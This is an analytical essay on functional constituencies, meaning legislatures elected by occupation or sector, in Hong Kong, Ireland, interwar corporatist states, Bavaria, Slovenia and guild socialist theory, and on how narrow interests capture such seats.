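# Functional constituencies: how representation by occupation or sector has worked, and how narrow interests captured it

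## What functional constituencies are and where they have been tried

A functional constituency is a group of electors, defined by occupation, sector or organisation, that elects its own member or members to a legislature or council. Most voters know only geographical constituencies, whose electors are the people living in an area. Functional representation means giving people a vote or a seat through their work, sector or organisation. Hong Kong fills a third of its legislature this way today, and Ireland has used a version of it for its upper house since 1938. Several European states created chambers for organised economic groups in the twentieth century, and a British socialist movement wanted to rebuild the state around the idea.

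In a geographical constituency, a nurse who lives in a suburb and works in a hospital across town votes with her neighbours, among them a shopkeeper and a retired bus driver, and the candidates talk about the local school and the traffic. In a functional constituency she votes with other health workers, wherever they live, and the candidates talk about staffing, pay and licensing. Supporters of giving her this second vote usually point to her expertise, and opponents to the extra weight it gives her.

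Slovenian law makes the same distinction. According to the National Council of Slovenia's *Elections*, permanent residents of a constituency may vote for the council's local members, and people who do the relevant work in the country may vote for its functional members. A foreign nurse in a Ljubljana hospital therefore has the same voting rights in her sector as her Slovenian colleagues, although she cannot stand for a seat. The vote is indirect, as professional organisations in health care choose electors, who then choose the sector's single member.

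The roll is the official list of those entitled to vote in a constituency. A geographical roll contains only people, but a functional roll may also contain corporate electors, which are companies or associations that appoint a person to cast their vote. Hong Kong has both kinds of elector. According to *The Electoral System* in the government's Hong Kong Yearbook, professionals such as lawyers and accountants generally vote as individuals, while voters in economic and social sectors are mostly corporate members of the main organisations. In September 2025 the functional rolls held 185,277 individuals and 8,397 corporate electors, against 4,138,992 people on the geographical rolls, according to *Final elector registers released* (2025). The Electoral Affairs Commission's *Breakdown of Electors in the Final Register of Functional Constituencies* shows that corporate electors choose 21 of the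 30 functional members, while individuals, who outnumber them 22 to one, choose nine.

Functional representation treats membership of a sector as a sign that a person or organisation stands to gain or lose from a decision, but this is only a rough guide. For example, hospital funding affects both nurses and their patients, but the patients are not on the health sector's electoral roll.

A representative body is captured when a group narrower than the one it is meant to represent controls it, or its decisions, for the narrower group's benefit. A constituency with a tiny electorate is not captured if its representative works hard for the whole sector, though the arrangement is unusual and perhaps unfair. One route to capture is membership gaming, in which people join an organisation, or create or relabel a member or organisation, to gain a vote or a nomination. For example, a businessman might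 register three dormant companies to get three corporate votes.

### The cases

Hong Kong's Legislative Council held its first elections in 1985, under British rule. Functional constituencies filled 12 of its 57 seats that year, 14 in 1988, 21 in 1991 and 30 of 60 in 1995, according to the Hong Kong Legislative Council's *The Composition of the Legislative Council (1985-2008)*. The number stayed at 30 through the handover to China in 1997, but the electorate shrank sharply. Chris Patten, the last British governor, had added nine broad constituencies and ended corporate voting, so more than 1.1 million people qualified to vote in functional constituencies in 1995. After the handover, the new authorities brought corporate voting back, and by 1998 fewer than 140,000 electors remained.

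According to the Hong Kong Legislative Council's *Overview and composition*, the council grew to 70 members in 2012, and five of the ten new seats went to a functional constituency called District Council (Second), bringing the number of functional seats to 35. Those five fit the term only loosely, because district councillors nominated the candidates but the voters were ordinary residents who had no other functional vote. Beijing rewrote the system in 2021. The council now has 90 seats, of which functional constituencies fill 30, geographical constituencies 20, and a 1,500-member Election Committee 40. Functional members vote on laws as full legislators, though for some business a split voting rule has required separate majorities in two groups of members.

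Ireland's upper house, the Seanad, has 60 members, and 43 of them are elected from five vocational panels, which are lists of candidates grouped by field of work. The Government of Ireland's *How the Seanad is Elected* (2020) lists 11 seats each for agriculture and labour, nine for industry and commerce, seven for administration, and five for culture and education. Registered nominating bodies, such as professional associations, put forward some of the candidates, and members of parliament put forward the rest. About 1,000 politicians elect the panel members, rather than people who work in those fields. These politicians are the members of the incoming lower house, the outgoing Seanad and the local councils. The Seanad can delay ordinary bills but cannot stop them.

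Corporatism, the doctrine and practice of organising politics through officially recognised bodies of employers, workers and professions, led to the creation of separate chambers between the two world wars. Germany's Weimar Republic set up the first, a provisional Reich Economic Council, in 1920. Organisations of employers, workers and other economic groups named most of its 326 members, who gave opinions on economic and social bills until the Nazi government dissolved the council in 1934. In Portugal, António Salazar's dictatorship set up a Corporative Chamber under the constitution of 1933. It only advised the National Assembly, and it lasted until the revolution of April 1974. Italy's chamber had the most formal power. Mussolini replaced the Chamber of Deputies in 1939 with a Chamber of Fasces and Corporations, which shared lawmaking with the government and the Senate until August 1943.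 The party and the state-run corporations nominated its members, without elections.

Corporatist chambers have also existed in democracies, where they have been weaker. Bavaria's constitution of 1946 created a Senate of 60 members. Farming, business, union, professional and welfare bodies elected most of them, and churches appointed their own. The Senate was meant to complement a parliament shaped by party politics, according to a later, unsuccessful reform bill in the Landtag, Bavaria's main parliament (*Gesetzentwurf zur Reform der Bayerischen Verfassung, den Senat betreffend*). The senators gave opinions and could delay a law, but the Landtag could override them by simple majority. Voters chose to abolish the Senate in February 1998, and the abolition took effect on 1 January 2000 (Bayerischer Landtag, *Gesetzentwurf der Staatsregierung zur Ausführung des Gesetzes zur Abschaffung des Bayerischen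 Senates*, 1999).

Slovenia's National Council, founded in 1992 and still sitting, has 40 members, 22 for local interests and 18 for functional ones. The National Council of Slovenia's *Composition* gives its aim as neutralising the influence of political parties. The councillors can propose laws and, within seven days of a law's adoption, send it back to the lower house. The lower house must then pass it by an absolute majority, and that second decision is final, according to the National Council of Slovenia's *Competences*. The Government of Slovenia's *National Council* describes a body without legislative power as such, while a Polish commentary on its rules of procedure, *Regulamin Rady Państwa Republiki Słowenii*, counts the veto among its "hard" powers. The commentary seems more accurate for a law that passed narrowly with many deputies absent, since an absolute majority can then be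 hard to assemble.

Guild socialists, active in Britain in the 1910s and 1920s, wanted self-governing guilds of workers to run each industry, with separate bodies to represent people as consumers and citizens. G. D. H. Cole, the movement's leading theorist, argued that nobody can represent another person as a whole, only in some purpose the two share. Under this plan, a nurse would have voted in a health guild, again as a consumer, and again as a resident. No country built a legislature this way, so there are no election results to test the guild socialists' arguments.

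In Macau, organisations also elect some members of the legislature. The Republic of China's 1947 constitution reserved some seats for occupational groups, but Taiwan's 1991 reforms removed those seats.

| Case | Who voted or chose | Functional seats | Power |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hong Kong, since 1985 | Professionals as individuals; companies and associations through a representative | 12 of 57 (1985), 30 of 60 (1995), 35 of 70 (2012), 30 of 90 (since 2021) | Decides, with the other members |
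| Ireland, since 1938 | About 1,000 national and local politicians | 43 of 60 | Delays bills |
| Weimar Germany, 1920–1934 | Economic organisations, for most seats | 326, the whole council | Advised |
| Portugal, 1933–1974 | Corporate and local bodies, with no public vote | Whole chamber | Advised |
| Italy, 1939–1943 | Fascist party organs and state-run corporations | Whole chamber | Shared lawmaking on paper, little in practice |
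| Bavaria, 1946–1999 | Economic, social, municipal and religious bodies | 60, the whole Senate | Advised and delayed |
| Slovenia, since 1992 | Electors from interest organisations | 18 of 40 | Advises, proposes laws, sends laws back |
| Guild socialism, 1910s–1920s | Guild members, under the proposal | None | None |

### Who captures a sector's seat

Sometimes an elite within the sector captures the seat, such as the large employers in a trade of mostly small firms, or the officers of an association whose ordinary members rarely attend. Having few electors makes this easy. Hong Kong's finance constituency has 112 electors, so 57 votes are enough to win any two-way race, and 36 are enough in the technology and innovation constituency. Corporate voting adds to the problem because one owner may control several companies, each of which may have a vote. The 937 electors in the labour constituency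 are organisations, so the people who control those organisations decide who represents the workers.

A political party can capture a sector such as fisheries or accountancy from outside, without caring about it. The party needs only candidates who qualify on paper and voters who follow its instructions, and almost all the voters for Ireland's Senate panels do. The panel ballot papers omit candidates' party affiliations, but in an electorate of about 1,000, county councillors probably know them already. A senator elected this way may know a great deal about farming, but she owes her seat to party colleagues, and farmers cannot vote her out.

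Unlike either of these captors, the government writes the rules. It can redraw the sectors, decide which organisations qualify for the roll, and add conditions for standing. Since 2021 a candidate for a Hong Kong functional seat has needed 10 to 20 nominations from within the constituency and two to four from each of the five sectors of the Election Committee, according to the Constitutional and Mainland Affairs Bureau's *Method for the Formation of the Legislative Council*. A candidate supported by every teacher in the city can therefore still fail to qualify. Officials called the change an improvement of the electoral system. Hong Kong Free Press, which published the amended law in *In full* (2021), described the result as vetting of candidates and fewer seats for the public to vote on. One of the constituencies created that year has 559 electors, who qualify through posts in national political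 bodies and organisations rather than through an occupation.

These captors can overlap, and in Fascist Italy the party and the government were one. But they call for different remedies. Giving every bank employee a vote would weaken the hold of a few bank owners, but it would not change a nomination rule that the government controls, and it might help a well-organised party.

### How to recognise capture

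The electoral roll is the place to start when examining a functional constituency, but its length alone does not settle much. Hong Kong's finance constituency has 112 electors partly because there are not many banks. It is more useful to ask who works in the sector but has no vote, such as the tellers. Between 2021 and 2025 the number of individuals on Hong Kong's functional rolls fell by about 12 per cent, from 210,675, while the number of corporate electors fell by about 2 per cent. Emigration, retirement and disaffection could each explain the drop in individuals, so it is a reason to investigate but not proof of anything. The total number of electors has since fallen to about 190,700, according to provisional figures in *Voter registers released* (2026).

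In Hong Kong's first functional elections, in 1985, five of the 12 seats were uncontested: one commercial, one industrial, the financial seat and both labour seats. The medical, teaching, legal and engineering seats all had at least two candidates. A single candidate may mean that a sector agrees, or that a few people chose the candidate in private. One election is not enough to tell which, but agreement becomes harder to believe when a seat goes uncontested repeatedly.

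The next step is to compare the winners with ordinary members of the sector by employer, party ties and previous posts. Turnout is a poor guide. With an hour of voting left in the December 2025 election, the state-owned China Daily (2025) reported a turnout of 39.48 per cent in the functional constituencies and 31.43 per cent in the geographical ones. In the Election Committee constituency it was 99.32 per cent, with only ten of 1,466 voters yet to vote. The highest turnout was in the smallest and most carefully selected electorate, which suggests that turnout partly measures how well someone has organised the voters.

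Capture requires that a narrow group benefit from the seat, so proving it depends on what members do in office, which is the hardest evidence to collect. The relevant votes are those that divide the sector itself, for example when large developers and small builders want different things. If a member sides with the same narrow group each time, against what most of the sector wants, that is good evidence of capture. An advisory chamber may hold few votes, and the influence may lie in committee work instead. Italy's Chamber of Fasces and Corporations had little power as a body, but business interests pressed its committees hard enough that the government had to take them into account.

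## Deciding whether to represent people by function

Before anyone registers voters by occupation or sector, they have to decide whether people's work is a good basis for representing them. G. D. H. Cole thought representation was honest only if it followed people's separate purposes, including work. Pope Pius XI thought organising society by profession would end class conflict. Hong Kong's colonial government wanted to secure seats for business and the professions as it introduced elections. Some objections defeat one of these arguments without affecting the others.

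### Representing a purpose instead of a person

Guild socialism took shape as a complete theory in 1912, in a series of articles in the *New Age*, a London weekly. Some earlier supporters had wanted to revive medieval crafts. As Cole (1922) told the story, the new version started from the trade unions and aimed at self-government in modern, large-scale industry. He set out the theory of representation behind it in *Social Theory* (1920). The argument runs roughly as follows:

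1. Each person has a will of their own, and nobody else's will can take its place. So nobody can represent another person as a whole.
2. People join associations for particular purposes and put only part of themselves into each one. A representative can act for that part, though always with some distortion.
3. The vaguer the purpose, the worse the representation. Members of parliament must deal with whatever turns up, so they represent nobody well on anything.
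4. Each main purpose in society therefore needs its own association and its own representatives, and people should have one vote in each function that interests them.
5. None of these associations should rule the others, so a joint body has to settle their disputes.

Cole's claim about wills is true, but it is a weaker objection to parliament than he thought. Most defenders of parliaments mean that a member may decide on behalf of tens of thousands of constituents until they remove her, not that her will literally replaces theirs. That kind of authority can cover an open-ended list of subjects, as a general power of attorney does. Hans Kelsen, the jurist who helped to draft Austria's constitution of 1920, agreed with Cole that it was a fiction to say parliament expresses the people's will, but he defended parliament as a compromise between self-government and the division of labour that any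 large society needs.

Cole also made a more practical argument, which I think most readers will find stronger. People are good at different things, so a voter who must choose one person for everything tends to choose someone colourless who will at least do no great harm. A nurse who likes a candidate's views on hospitals but dislikes his views on trade cannot express both opinions with one vote, though she could with two.

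Cole also noticed that voters stop existing as a group once a parliamentary election is over. A guild or a union goes on meeting, so its members can advise their representative, complain to her and in the end recall her, without having to bind her with instructions beforehand. This only works if members turn up. When they don't, Cole wrote, committees become clannish, and people protect a colleague they know is not the best man for the job because they can't "let down old Jones". He proposed defining representatives' powers narrowly and keeping members active, which he expected to be easier in a body that dealt with the members' own affairs.

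Critics complained that people would have to vote too many times. Cole called this objection foolish because anyone who did not care about a subject could abstain, and he preferred a few keen voters to a vast electorate voting without interest or knowledge. His reply is fair if those who abstain are merely indifferent. But by that preference alone, Hong Kong's finance constituency, with its 112 well-informed electors, would be better than a city-wide vote. Cole cannot have wanted that, since he meant everyone with an interest to be able to vote.

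### What members of a sector share

Cole thought only some shared purposes deserved representation. He defined an association's "function" as a purpose that its members really have and that fits with the good of society as a whole. In his view, a group that makes useful goods mainly for profit has perverted its function, as has a police force that protects one class. Someone has to judge which purposes qualify. Cole admitted that this depends on the kind of society one wants, and he expected never to agree about it with Mr Colvin of the *Morning Post*, a conservative newspaper.

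In most industries in 1920, employers and workers had separate organisations that pursued opposite policies on the same questions. Cole counted this as a double failure, because two bodies were trying to do one job and fighting over it. In his plan, the guild would include everyone who worked in the industry, and there would be no private owners. He did not argue that an employers' federation and a trade union should each have a seat in a legislature, and his premises give little support to a constituency made up of companies.

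The Catholic version of representation by function put employers and workers in the same bodies. In *Quadragesimo Anno*, issued in May 1931, forty years after Leo XIII's encyclical on the condition of workers, Pius XI proposed a new social order. He argued that a society founded on classes with opposed aims is unstable, and that social policy should devote itself to "the re-establishment of the Industries and Professions" (quoted in The Catholic Thing, 2018), where a profession includes both the employer and his employees. He reasoned that people who do the same work form professional bodies as naturally as people who live near each other form towns. Matters common to the whole profession should come first, though employers and workers could deliberate separately when their interests diverged.

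Before the encyclical, the German Catholic writers Wilhelm von Ketteler and Franz Hitze had criticized parliaments for lacking functional representation, according to Williamson's *Varieties of Corporatism*. Hitze thought laws should express the interests of lasting social groups rather than those of whatever majority happened to exist at the time.

Under this plan, a nurse and the owner of her hospital would belong to one health profession, which would represent them both. Whether they share enough for this to work is an empirical question, but Pius XI partly treated agreement as a goal for the new bodies instead of assuming it already existed. That makes the theory hard to test, because agreement counts as success and conflict as a sign that the profession needs more organisation. It also gives an advantage to whoever has the power to announce the profession's position. Pius XI saw some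 of this danger in Fascist Italy, where he noted the fear that the state was replacing free activity instead of assisting it.

The encyclical found supporters in Ireland, where Éamon de Valera's government abolished the upper house in 1936 and then needed a new one. Catholic academics such as Michael Tierney and Alfred O'Rahilly argued for vocational organisation, and the government drew on the minority report of a commission on the second chamber. De Valera took the panels from this school of thought, but he thought Irish vocational groups were too poorly organised to elect the members. The 1937 constitution lets parliament transfer seats to direct election by vocational groups. Because the professions themselves were not given the vote, Ireland did little to test the argument that members of a profession share a common interest.

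### Hong Kong's case for sector seats

*The Further Development of Representative Government in Hong Kong* (1984), a Green Paper that the Hong Kong Government issued for public comment, proposed that some members of the Legislative Council be elected indirectly. Until then, the governor had appointed every member who was not an official. The paper contains no philosophy of representation or theology of work.

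The proposal built on the way the governor already chose members of the council. Hong Kong people shared interests based on where they lived and on their occupations, and the governor had long drawn his appointees from both kinds of group. The 29 appointed members who were not officials had links with commerce, law, medicine, education, trade unions and other fields. The paper called these groups "constituencies", some with a very long history, although none had ever elected anybody to the council. The governor had chosen the members for their personal merits, not as representatives of a sector. Under the proposal, the groups would gain the right to elect members.

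In a speech preserved in the British Foreign and Commonwealth Office file *Constitutional development in Hong Kong* (1984), a government speaker conceded that the sectors named in the Green Paper tended to be those traditionally represented on the councils. Any other group would have to be large and important enough to justify a seat, and the number of seats would follow each group's "size and significance". The Green Paper gave no formula for either.

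The officials preferred this to direct elections by universal suffrage for three reasons. They said sector members had brought specialist knowledge to the council. They feared that direct elections would quickly bring adversarial politics to a place that had been governed by consultation and consensus, at a delicate moment when Britain was negotiating the territory's return to China. And they wanted to give full weight to the economic and professional sectors, which they called essential to future confidence and prosperity.

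The most familiar argument for functional constituencies is that they bring expertise into the legislature, but this is also the easiest benefit to get without elections. A governor can appoint experts, and a committee can call them as witnesses. At most, an election lets members of the profession, rather than the government, decide which expert to trust. The argument is therefore much stronger for a constituency in which all doctors vote than for one in which a few company directors do.

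Given the circumstances of 1984, the worry about adversarial politics deserves more sympathy than it usually gets. But declining to hold direct elections does not stop sectors from disagreeing, and the uncontested seats of 1985 do not prove that it did.

The argument from confidence is that if business owners can move their money out of the territory, and everyone else would suffer if they did, giving them seats is a way of persuading them to stay. This may be prudent, but it rests on their power to leave, and it gives no reason to think that they understand the public interest better or have more to lose. A tenant who cannot afford to emigrate may have a greater stake in how Hong Kong is run. Some commentators objected at the time that the scheme favoured professionals and wealthier people, who could already lobby for what they wanted.

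Cole would have had a related complaint. His plan gave everyone several votes because everyone has several functions. Hong Kong let some residents vote in both their sector and their neighbourhood, while the rest voted only in their neighbourhood. The officials accepted the idea that a common purpose can be represented, but they dropped the requirement that everyone have a vote in each function that concerns them, the rule that made Cole's scheme egalitarian.

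The Hong Kong Government's White Paper of the same title restated a proposal for six functional members in 1985 and 12 in 1988, but the council already had all 12 in 1985. The Green Paper had described direct elections as premature and left them to a later review. Functional seats therefore began as one stage of a gradual programme, but they have now lasted more than 40 years.

### One vote for each interest

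Cole's scheme needed a way to represent people as something other than workers. In *Social Theory* he divided economic life into production and consumption. Coal mining affects miners quite differently from everybody else, so he wanted miners to run the mines. But everybody needs heating in broadly the same way, so he wanted a body elected by everybody to look after their interests as users. He saw the state as one association among others, which should deal with whatever affects all its members more or less equally, including incomes, the general level of prices and personal relations such as marriage.

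Cole (1920) refers readers to *Guild Socialism Re-stated*, published the same year, for the practical details. There he proposed a guild for each industry, with its workers choosing their own managers. The public would deal with these guilds through a Co-operative Council for household goods and a Collective Utilities Council for services such as gas, water and transport. It would deal with the health and education guilds through a Health Council and a Cultural Council. Local, regional and national bodies called communes would bring the guilds and councils together.

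The nurse would vote in her guild and also as a shopper, bus user, patient and parent. The Health Council would represent her patients.

A common objection to functional representation is that a person is more than their job. This is a good objection to the occupational chambers of the corporatist states, but it is weak against Cole because he started from the same point. He replaced "one man, one vote" with a rule that a man should have "as many votes as interests", but only one vote on each interest.

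The unequal weight of those interests is a harder problem. A person who needs dialysis three times a week and a person who last saw a doctor ten years ago would each have one vote for the Health Council. Cole accepted this. He said that equal votes do not make people equal, and that the better man should "pull his weight" by influencing others. His answer is reasonable but incomplete, because the people with the greatest stake in a service are sometimes the least able to campaign about it.

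The answer does not help when one person's own interests conflict. Suppose that the nurse wants higher pay, cheaper food and lower taxes. In a parliamentary election she chooses between packages that show, at least vaguely, how much of one thing their supporters would give up to get another. Under Cole's plan she can vote for a tough negotiator in the guild and an equally tough one on the Co-operative Council, but she never votes on how much pay she would give up for cheaper food. Cole argued in *Social Theory* that nobody can be reduced to a function, because each person's self chooses between their functions and puts them in order, but his constitution leaves that ordering to someone else.

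### Settling disputes between functions

Cole gave this job to a joint council of the essential associations, which included at least the political, producers' and consumers' bodies. He would not give it to the state, because the state would then judge its own disputes with a church or a trade union. The joint council would control the courts and the police. It could not execute anyone because, in his view, people put only part of themselves into social organisation and society has no claim on the rest.

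In his system, each functional body would make the rules on its own subject, and a question would go to the joint council only if it affected people in more than one capacity. The council would be "less an administrative or legislative body" than a court of appeal. He expected readers to call this a vocational second chamber, but he rejected the comparison because both houses of a two-chamber legislature deal with every kind of law.

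The council seems unlikely to have stayed so modest, because almost every important question affects people in more than one capacity. A decision about coal touches miners' pay, the price of heating, the railways that carry the coal and the taxes that might subsidise it. In *Guild Socialism Re-stated* the national commune has to allocate resources between industries, settle disputes over prices, mark the boundaries between functions and handle foreign relations, which is most of what parliaments argue about. Guilds and consumer councils would have chosen its representatives for narrower purposes, so by Cole's own standard they would represent people poorly on the questions that mattered most. He could fairly reply that they would at least know their subjects and answer to active bodies of members, but his system would still have had the problem he found in parliament.

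Kelsen made two connected objections to vocational representation in the 1929 edition of *The Essence and Value of Democracy*. First, people in the same occupation share some interests, but their most important ones often lie elsewhere. A farmer may care as much about marriage law or religious schooling as about grain prices, and other farmers will disagree with him about both. Second, the occupational principle provides no way to settle conflicts between occupational groups, so someone outside them has to decide, either a parliament elected by everyone or an autocrat. Kelsen suspected that some supporters of vocational representation would be happy with the autocrat. He thought it suggestive that demands for vocational chambers grew when workers were close to winning majorities in ordinary parliaments.

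His remark about motives does not apply to Cole, who wanted more power for workers. It fits interwar corporatism better, since Italy's corporate chamber left the final decisions to a dictator. The argument about conflicts applies to everyone, including Cole, who saw the need for an outside arbiter but tried to form one from the parties to the dispute.

Harold Laski, a political theorist at the London School of Economics, shared much of Cole's hostility to an all-powerful state, but he too came to defend a general parliament. In *A Grammar of Politics* (1925) he argued that vocational bodies are good at vocational questions but have no special standing on general ones. Doctors have a professional view about hospitals but not about a peace treaty, so their vote on the treaty would show only what some citizens who happen to be doctors think. Laski wanted one legislature, elected by universal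 suffrage, to make the final decisions, and governments to consult organised interests before acting. Cole could answer that he never meant doctors to vote on treaties as doctors. That meets the objection as far as the guilds themselves are concerned, but the treaty would still go to a joint council on which the guilds had seats.

In *A Constitution for the Socialist Commonwealth of Great Britain* (1920), Sidney and Beatrice Webb proposed dividing parliament's work between two bodies. A Political Parliament would handle foreign affairs, defence and justice, and a Social Parliament would handle the economy and public services. Voters would elect both by geographical constituency rather than by occupation. The Webbs were the leading writers of the Fabian Society, a group of gradualist socialists in which Cole and other guild socialists had been rebels.

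The Webbs agreed with Cole that one assembly could not do everything well and that voters should be able to choose different people for different subjects, but they refused to let occupations elect either house. Their long study of trade unions and workers' co-operatives had led them to believe that organised producers tend to protect their own methods and keep newcomers out, at consumers' expense. Members of a trade also have no special competence in the affairs of other trades, which would make up nearly all the business of a national assembly. The Webbs were willing to give workers' organisations a share in management, but wanted the community to have the final say.

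Their plan avoids the nurse's problem within the economy, since the Social Parliament would deal with wages, prices and public services together. But dividing questions between the two houses creates another problem, because trade policy is both foreign and economic, and an army needs money. Laski objected that nobody could keep the two sets of questions apart. Beatrice Webb still supported the idea, and in The Spectator (1931) she proposed a version with two assemblies, each with its own executive, to relieve an overworked Cabinet.

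Some guild socialists also changed their position. S. G. Hobson, who was prominent in the movement from the start, later wrote *Functional socialism*, in which he imagined a second chamber for economic work alongside a House of Commons confined to politics. The Commons would have the last word when the two clashed. His plan is close to the vocational second chamber that Cole had carefully distinguished from his own, and Hobson in effect conceded Kelsen's point about who should settle conflicts. Hobson also worried that larger groups would overwhelm small ones in a mass vote, and suggested treating each group as a unit. This does not remove the difficulty, because somebody must then decide what counts as a group.

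### The building guilds, 1920–1923

Hobson had already tried to put part of the theory into practice by founding a building guild in Manchester in 1920. Tribune's *When Socialists Built Our Homes* (2022) explains that building was a good industry to start with because it needed little fixed capital, its labour was local, and Lloyd George's government had promised homes for returning soldiers and was willing to experiment. The idea spread quickly, and in 1921 about 140 guilds combined to form the National Building Guild.

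The guilds had almost no capital. They could start without it because local councils, which commissioned houses with state support under the Housing Act of 1919, could pay builders as the work went on. The councils covered a guild's costs and added an allowance, which let the guild pay its workers during bad weather and sickness. Private builders usually sent men home without pay when it rained.

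The Ministry of Health, which was responsible for housing, agreed terms with the Manchester guild in June 1920 (Hansard, 1920). By November it had approved eight contracts for 1,003 houses, and the minister, Christopher Addison, told the Commons that he would limit the number until he had seen how the system worked (Hansard, November 1920). He had agreed to 20 contracts by February 1921, according to *The housing question*. His reason was that private builders were charging too much in some places. The ministry's Director of Production disagreed with the guild contract and resigned over it (Hansard, 1921).

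By most accounts the guild's houses were good. N.Z. Building Progress (1921), a New Zealand trade magazine, quoted a council surveyor who thought the work far superior to that of any other contractor in his district, and a senior ministry official who called one Manchester estate the best in England and Wales. The article was favourable to the guild, so these quotations are weaker evidence than a systematic inspection would be, but both people worked for the guild's customers and had little obvious reason to flatter it.

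In 1921 the government cut back its housing programme and stopped offering contracts that covered a builder's costs. The guilds now had to bid against private firms at prices fixed in advance, and to borrow money for materials before they were paid. A hostile socialist article, *Guild “Socialism.” A Good Thing for Capitalist Ratepayers*, had predicted trouble of this sort. The writer argued that a guild could promise its members steady work only while it won contracts, and that to win them it would have to drive its workers as hard as any capitalist did. The article pointed out that Hobson himself was already discussing how to make guild workers work faster.

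By April 1923 the National Building Guild was in liquidation. Neville Chamberlain, by then the minister, told the Commons that building guilds had completed 1,900 houses under the state scheme and that 301 remained unbuilt or unfinished (Hansard, 1923). The completed houses were roughly one per cent of those built under the 1919 Act. A few days later he gave the guild's paid-up capital as £20 (Hansard, 1923). Local councils had needed to arrange to have the houses finished in 15 cases, and eight of those jobs were still unfinished. The following year an MP claimed that every guild that had built houses under the scheme had gone into compulsory liquidation, but the new minister said he did not know their history well enough to confirm it (Hansard, 1924).

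With £20 of capital, even a well-run firm would have struggled to survive a year of falling prices and late payments. The guilds also made mistakes, such as expanding quickly without reserves. Pribićević (1959), a historian of the movement for workers' control, attributes its wider decline partly to government opposition, the slump that began at the end of 1920 and weaknesses in the unions' own policy. The episode suggests that workers could organise good building work, and that an enterprise with almost no capital and one dominant customer depends on that customer's goodwill. It provides little evidence about whether occupations should elect legislators.

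The building guilds operated without the other institutions Cole had proposed, such as a consumers' council to bargain with them over prices and a joint body to hear appeals. They made no laws and sent nobody to a legislature. Councils elected by residents ordered the houses, and a minister answerable to an ordinary parliament decided how to pay for them. Even large profits for the guilds would not have made it easier to answer Kelsen's question about who should settle conflicts between sectors.

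Trade union membership made a builder a member of the guild, with a vote for its committee. The 12 unions behind the London guild had about 60,000 members, far more than the guild could ever have employed, so most of the people entitled to choose its managers worked elsewhere. They belonged to the right occupation, but they had no money in the guild, and most would not lose a job if it failed. The guild's own workers, its creditors and the councils that had to finish the houses bore most of that risk.

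## Dividing seats between sectors and weighting votes

The designers of a functional chamber have to list the sectors and then decide how many seats each one gets. The standard method for geographical constituencies, at least in principle, is to move the boundaries until each has roughly the same number of residents. Sectors such as nursing and banking can't be equalised by moving a boundary between them. People also disagree about what to count, since a sector can have many workers but little output, or the reverse.

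### Ten seats for three sectors

Suppose an island has three sectors, care, farming and banking, and a council with ten seats to divide among them. The council will soon have to decide whether to build a reservoir that would flood some of the farmland. The table uses made-up figures. The number in brackets is how many seats a sector would get if the island divided seats by that measure alone.

| Measure | Care | Farming | Banking |
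|---|---|---|---|
| Workers | 60,000 (6) | 30,000 (3) | 10,000 (1) |
| Yearly output | £1.5 billion (3) | £1 billion (2) | £2.5 billion (5) |
| Taxes paid | £100 million (2) | £50 million (1) | £350 million (7) |
| Possible loss from the reservoir | £10 million (1) | £80 million (8) | £10 million (1) |

Care workers control the council if the island counts people, bankers if it counts taxes, and farmers if it counts possible losses. If it counts output, no sector has a majority, but the bankers can block any motion that needs six votes.

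Each measure has flaws. A headcount of workers leaves out a woman who has given up her job to care for her father all day. Statisticians usually value public services at what they cost to provide, so a pay cut for nurses would shrink the care sector's output on paper and could lose it a seat. Counting taxes has some appeal because people who finance a council have a reason to watch its spending, but a sector's tax bill depends on tax law, which the council itself may write.

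Stake is the hardest measure to use, though it seems the fairest. Somebody has to estimate the losses, and the farmers have an incentive to exaggerate theirs. The banks might barely notice a loss of £10 million that could close several care homes. If the council votes next month on closing the hospital, eight seats for farmers would make no sense. The island would have to divide the seats again for every decision, or choose one stake and use it for all of them.

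A sector's power is also not proportional to its number of seats. In a ten-member body that votes by simple majority, six members who always vote together control every decision, and the other four have no power unless one of the six changes sides. It therefore matters whether a sector entitled to 5.4 seats is rounded up to six.

The island could avoid measuring anything by giving each sector one seat, but then the list of sectors matters more. If the bankers persuade the government to treat banks, insurers and stockbrokers as separate sectors, they will hold three seats out of five even though their industry has not grown. Ireland's constitution limits such imbalances by requiring between five and 11 seats for each vocational panel, and lets parliament set the exact numbers within that range.

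### Germany's bargain of 1920

Article 165 of Germany's 1919 constitution required a national economic council to represent all important occupational groups according to their economic and social importance, but gave no way to measure that importance. In March 1919, before the constitution was finished, discussion of the labour minister's draft centred on who would sit in the council and on limits to its role in lawmaking, according to DGB Rechtsschutz, the legal service of Germany's trade union federation.

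The German government created a provisional council in May 1920 and divided its 326 members into ten groups. Agriculture and forestry had 68 seats, and so did industry. Commerce, banking and insurance had 44, crafts 36, transport and public enterprises 34, consumers 30, civil servants and the liberal professions 16, and gardening and fishing six. The Reichsrat, the chamber of the states, chose 12 members with knowledge of regional economies, and the national government chose the remaining 12.

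Farming and industry had 68 seats each, which looks like the result of a bargain, since the two sectors are unlikely to have been exactly equal on any serious measure. Consumers had about nine per cent of the seats, although every German was a consumer.

Joint bodies of employers and trade unions named 116 of the members. Wilhelm Steinberg's essay in *Das Problem der Wirtschaftsdemokratie* (1929), a collection critical of the unions' plans for the economy, describes the dispute over each group's economic weight as very petty. Steinberg wrote from the employers' side, but he had no obvious reason to make the employers' own negotiators look petty.

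The council reached 326 members because no interest could be left out, according to H. Göppert's chapter in *Die deutsche Wirtschaft* (1926). The New Republic's *Federal Economic Council* attributes the size to the council's origins in the revolution of 1918–1919, when Germans wanted something closer to an economic parliament than to a panel of advisers. Both explanations may be right, since a government facing a revolution cannot easily refuse any trade a seat.

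The members were supposed to speak for the whole people and take no instructions. In practice, Göppert wrote, their views were fixed, and anyone could usually predict the result of a debate before it started. If that was true, the division of seats largely decided the results. Göppert was not neutral, since he wanted to replace the council with a small advisory committee, but the council's later reorganisation supports his account. According to Archivportal-D, a catalogue of German archives, conflicts between employers and workers led the council to replace its ten groups with three sections, one for employers, one for workers and one for members from outside business.

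This reorganisation made much of the earlier haggling look pointless, because the negotiators had argued about how many seats farming should have compared with industry, while the members mostly divided into employers and employees. Slovenia's National Council has four seats for each of those two groups, so its seat allocation at least reflects that division from the start.

The German council only gave advice, so a poor division of seats mattered less there than in Hong Kong's Legislative Council, where a sector with too many seats can help to pass or defeat a law. Göppert pointed out that the German government was free to leave the council without any influence, and thought this had already happened by the time he wrote.

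### One seat each in Hong Kong

Hong Kong's officials gave most sectors a single seat, whatever their size. In 1985 only commerce, industry and labour had two seats each. Commerce and industry each had two large business associations, and each association became the basis of a constituency. Finance, teaching, law, medicine and social services had one seat each, and engineers shared one with architects, surveyors and planners. Business, including finance, held five of the 12 seats, and trade unions held two.

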